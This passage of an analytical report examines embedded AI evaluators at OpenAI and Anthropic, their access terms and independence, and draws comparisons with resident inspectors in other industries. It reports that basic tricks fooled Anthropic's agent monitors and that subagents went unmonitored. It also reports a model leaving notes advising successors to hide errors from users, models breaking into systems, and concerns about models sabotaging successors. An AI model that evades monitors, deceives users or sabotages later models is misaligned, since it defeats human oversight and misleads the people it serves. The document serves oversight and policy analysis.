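With nobody on site, belief falls from 92.7% to 86.7% after six months. Evaluators who notice 80% of changes keep it at 91.1%. Those who notice only 20%, perhaps because most changes happen in systems they can't see, keep it at 87.6%, barely higher than with nobody there. Permanent on-site evaluators therefore add little without broad access. They also have to report what they see. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, which could still leave outsiders three months behind.

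### Resident inspectors

American regulators already keep inspectors permanently on site in several industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has a continuous presence at national banks with assets above $500 billion. Nobody may slaughter an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is there.

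These inspectors have legal powers that no AI evaluator has. A nuclear plant must give its resident inspectors office space, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Bank examiners can question a bank's officers under oath. The rule for slaughterhouses is the strictest, because one that sends its inspector away must stop work. A comparable rule for AI would prevent a developer from starting a training run while denying its evaluators access.

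Resident inspectors can still miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity the size of an American football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up for years while the plant had resident inspectors. Two people can't check everything in a power station, so residents examine samples, as visiting inspectors do, but on many more days.

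### Short stays in 2026

The first embedded assessments were much more modest. In a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, METR attacked part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Besides the mislabelled traffic described earlier, METR found that the system wasn't monitoring subagents, the helper agents an agent starts for itself, and that basic tricks reliably fooled the monitors. Anthropic fixed the subagent bug within a day. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's published account doesn't include any test of whether staff responded properly to alerts.

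METR's second stay was at OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days there. OpenAI then agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days in July and August. The material included about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. To read the board alone in six days, each of the three would have had to read about 67,000 entries a day.

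The investigators handed much of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators couldn't query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. They still produced a detailed public account of what the agents had done, which no test of a released model could have supplied.

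METR and Redwood also carried out a pilot review at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 and found weaknesses in the system they examined. They judged the system as it stood by July 21, three weeks before the review ended, and did not verify the fixes.

### Promises and conditions

In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The company could remove certain confidential material from their reports, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. On September 12, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

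Six days later, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which said what such promises would need to include:

- Evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on what they find.
- Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them disclose their disagreements.
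- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests, and only within a time limit.
- The company can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding survives such conclusions.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

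Some signatories work for organisations that hope to embed evaluators in developers, so they have an interest in generous access. But several conditions would restrict the evaluators too, and the rule about other business would exclude some of them.

Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators less in private negotiations than they had promised in public. As late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, said two people familiar with the talks, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said that this wasn't accurate for all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking approval over whole reports.

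### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions and the assessors' announcements.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
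| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine the measures meant to align or control them, and whether training encourages this | Relevant code and data, records of reinforcement learning, intermediate checkpoints | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date | A sample of that run's checkpoints, training episodes and test results, plus its monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
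| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their full written reasoning, selected tests, many old transcripts | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

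*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes how a six-person Apollo team will work inside OpenAI for four months. One of Apollo's concerns is that a model might sabotage its successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised later versions to hide errors from users. If that happened often, a fault in one training run could spread to the next without any engineer making a mistake.

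Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, named models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it makes OpenAI look bad. OpenAI can also redact some of the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo may say publicly how the gaps affect those conclusions.

METR will set its own priorities within the one run. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to another METR assessment of its monitors. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

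Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay starting in early December. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the stay, and Transluce will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. An unexplained refusal could be as informative as some of the findings. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives can't settle.

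The public version will leave out any results on internal-only models, which are the closest to OpenAI's future runs. The research models behind the Hugging Face break-in were internal-only. If Transluce had found signs of trouble in them in June under these terms, it could have told the committee but not Hugging Face.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics have mostly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes, only two of them seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation.

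The assessors don't claim that OpenAI has kept the promise. Transluce says its access isn't "employee-like". Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official confirmation of what they learn informally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody forced it to, but says that the arrangement falls short of Altman's commitment.

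That seems fair. A first pilot can reasonably be small, and the agreed access grew from two days in July to four months by November. But the lack of an official standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than it had promised, especially as the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a good test of OpenAI's reply.

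The restrictions on talking to staff may do the most harm to outsiders' confidence in later runs. Evidence of an undeclared run is unlikely to be in the files a developer hands over, but an engineer might mention one in conversation. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but Apollo may know about a problem and be able to publish only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

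Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face incident. Colleagues who believe Korbak's account, whether or not it is correct, will probably say less to the next evaluator.

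### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. That appears to conflict with the forum's condition against other significant business. When it announced the choice, Anthropic said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

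According to Reuters, Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators that are new to it. If that applies to Faculty, Anthropic's first permanent evaluator, Faculty would have less editorial freedom than METR had on its three-week visit. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. METR was investigating the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

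Each company's arrangement therefore gives outsiders part of what they need. Anthropic has promised access without an end date, but to an evaluator that has commercial ties to the company. OpenAI has chosen mostly nonprofit assessors, which are more plausibly independent, but the stays announced so far last six weeks to four months.

### What permanence costs

An evaluator who stays for a year will see far more trade secrets than one who stays for a week. The companies fear that evaluators could carry these secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and forbidding anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would weaken the evaluation, because few engineers will criticise their managers in front of a colleague, and an evaluator confined to one company can't compare it with others.

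Controlling what evaluators take out of the building seems better than controlling what they see inside it. Developers could do this with company laptops, logs of what evaluators open and a ban on taking copies home. Charnock and colleagues suggest that such limits could make developers willing to allow wider access on site.

Evaluators may also start to see things as their hosts do. They eat in the same canteen, depend on the same engineers for help, and may hope for a job there. Rotating staff reduces this risk, but each new evaluator has to learn the systems from scratch. Rules in nuclear power, banking and auditing require rotation or a cooling-off period before an inspector can join the inspected firm, and OpenAI's protocols for the assessments also include cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who are not embedded should review the findings from time to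 time.

Organisations can have such conflicts too. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. That work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should give it less weight as a check on the company.

Few people can do this work. Placing a permanent team of six, the size of Apollo's, at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 experienced evaluators, and more if they rotated. METR, Apollo and Transluce are small organisations with other work to do. The shortage makes it more tempting to delegate the reading to AI agents, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

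Evaluators also need funding. Transluce is accepting only computing costs, equipment and a place to work from OpenAI, which protects its independence but means that donors must cover the salaries. Nuclear plants and national banks pay for much of their own inspection through fees. These fees compromise inspection less than they might, because a bank can't replace its regulator with a friendlier one. An AI developer has much more influence if it both pays the evaluator and decides whether to renew the contract. Payment would be less of a problem if developers paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the evaluators.

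### Internal audit

Companies in many industries have internal auditors, who are employees but don't belong to the teams they check and usually report to a committee of the board. An AI developer's internal auditors could check the sign-off for every reinforcement-learning run before it started. They would already have site access, and the company would worry less about leaks. They could also keep the log of material changes that outsiders need to tell when an old finding no longer applies.

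Outsiders can't rely on internal auditors alone, because the company can fire or ignore them and their reports are normally confidential. But external evaluators could test their work. Suppose that internal auditors check all 40 runs in a year and get four wrong, and external evaluators repeat eight of the checks, chosen at random. As with the earlier sample of eight runs, the evaluators have a 61% chance of finding at least one of the errors. If they repeat the exercise each year and find none, outsiders gain some reason to trust the checks that nobody repeated.

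Internal audit would work well for Orrin, the honest developer that keeps reorganising. It would do little about Pell, whose managers comply only while outsiders are watching and could steer the auditors away from violations.

### Evidence about runs that have not started

METR's new assessment could give strong evidence about OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. It would be weaker evidence about the next run, because it covers only one run and the next will have different environments and probably a more capable model. Apollo's four months of access might overlap with the start of a new run, but that access covers only named models, so OpenAI would have to agree to add the new one.

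Transluce's work may apply better to later models, because OpenAI will presumably reuse many of the same alignment tests. If Transluce finds that the tests miss deception, outsiders will know to discount good results next year. A finding that the tests work well will hold until models become better at recognising them. Goodfire comes closest to watching training as it happens, but its findings go mainly to the people doing the training.

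Only an evaluator who stays at the developer will be there when a new run starts. Even they have no evidence about the run until somebody plans it, but they can then read the configuration file, open a sample of the environments and test whether the network filter covers the new jobs before training begins. During training, they can watch what the model learns. For a developer like Pell, this works even if it complies only because the evaluator is present, since outsiders want the run to follow the rules whatever the motive.

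Pell's obvious response would be to move the run to a cluster the evaluators can't see. A resident evaluator at headquarters might never hear of it, so the completeness claim still depends on accounting for the developer's chips. For declared runs, the evaluators need the right to be told about each one before it starts. None of OpenAI's four agreements, as announced, includes this right.

Anthropic will soon have a chance to let evaluators working inside the company follow a training run from the start. According to EconoTimes, the company has postponed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027 and will wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research. If the evaluators have their desks and permissions by January, they could examine the plans before the run starts and test the new model during the 14-day wait. If they arrive in March, the run may already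 be under way, with its environments chosen and its first checkpoints saved.
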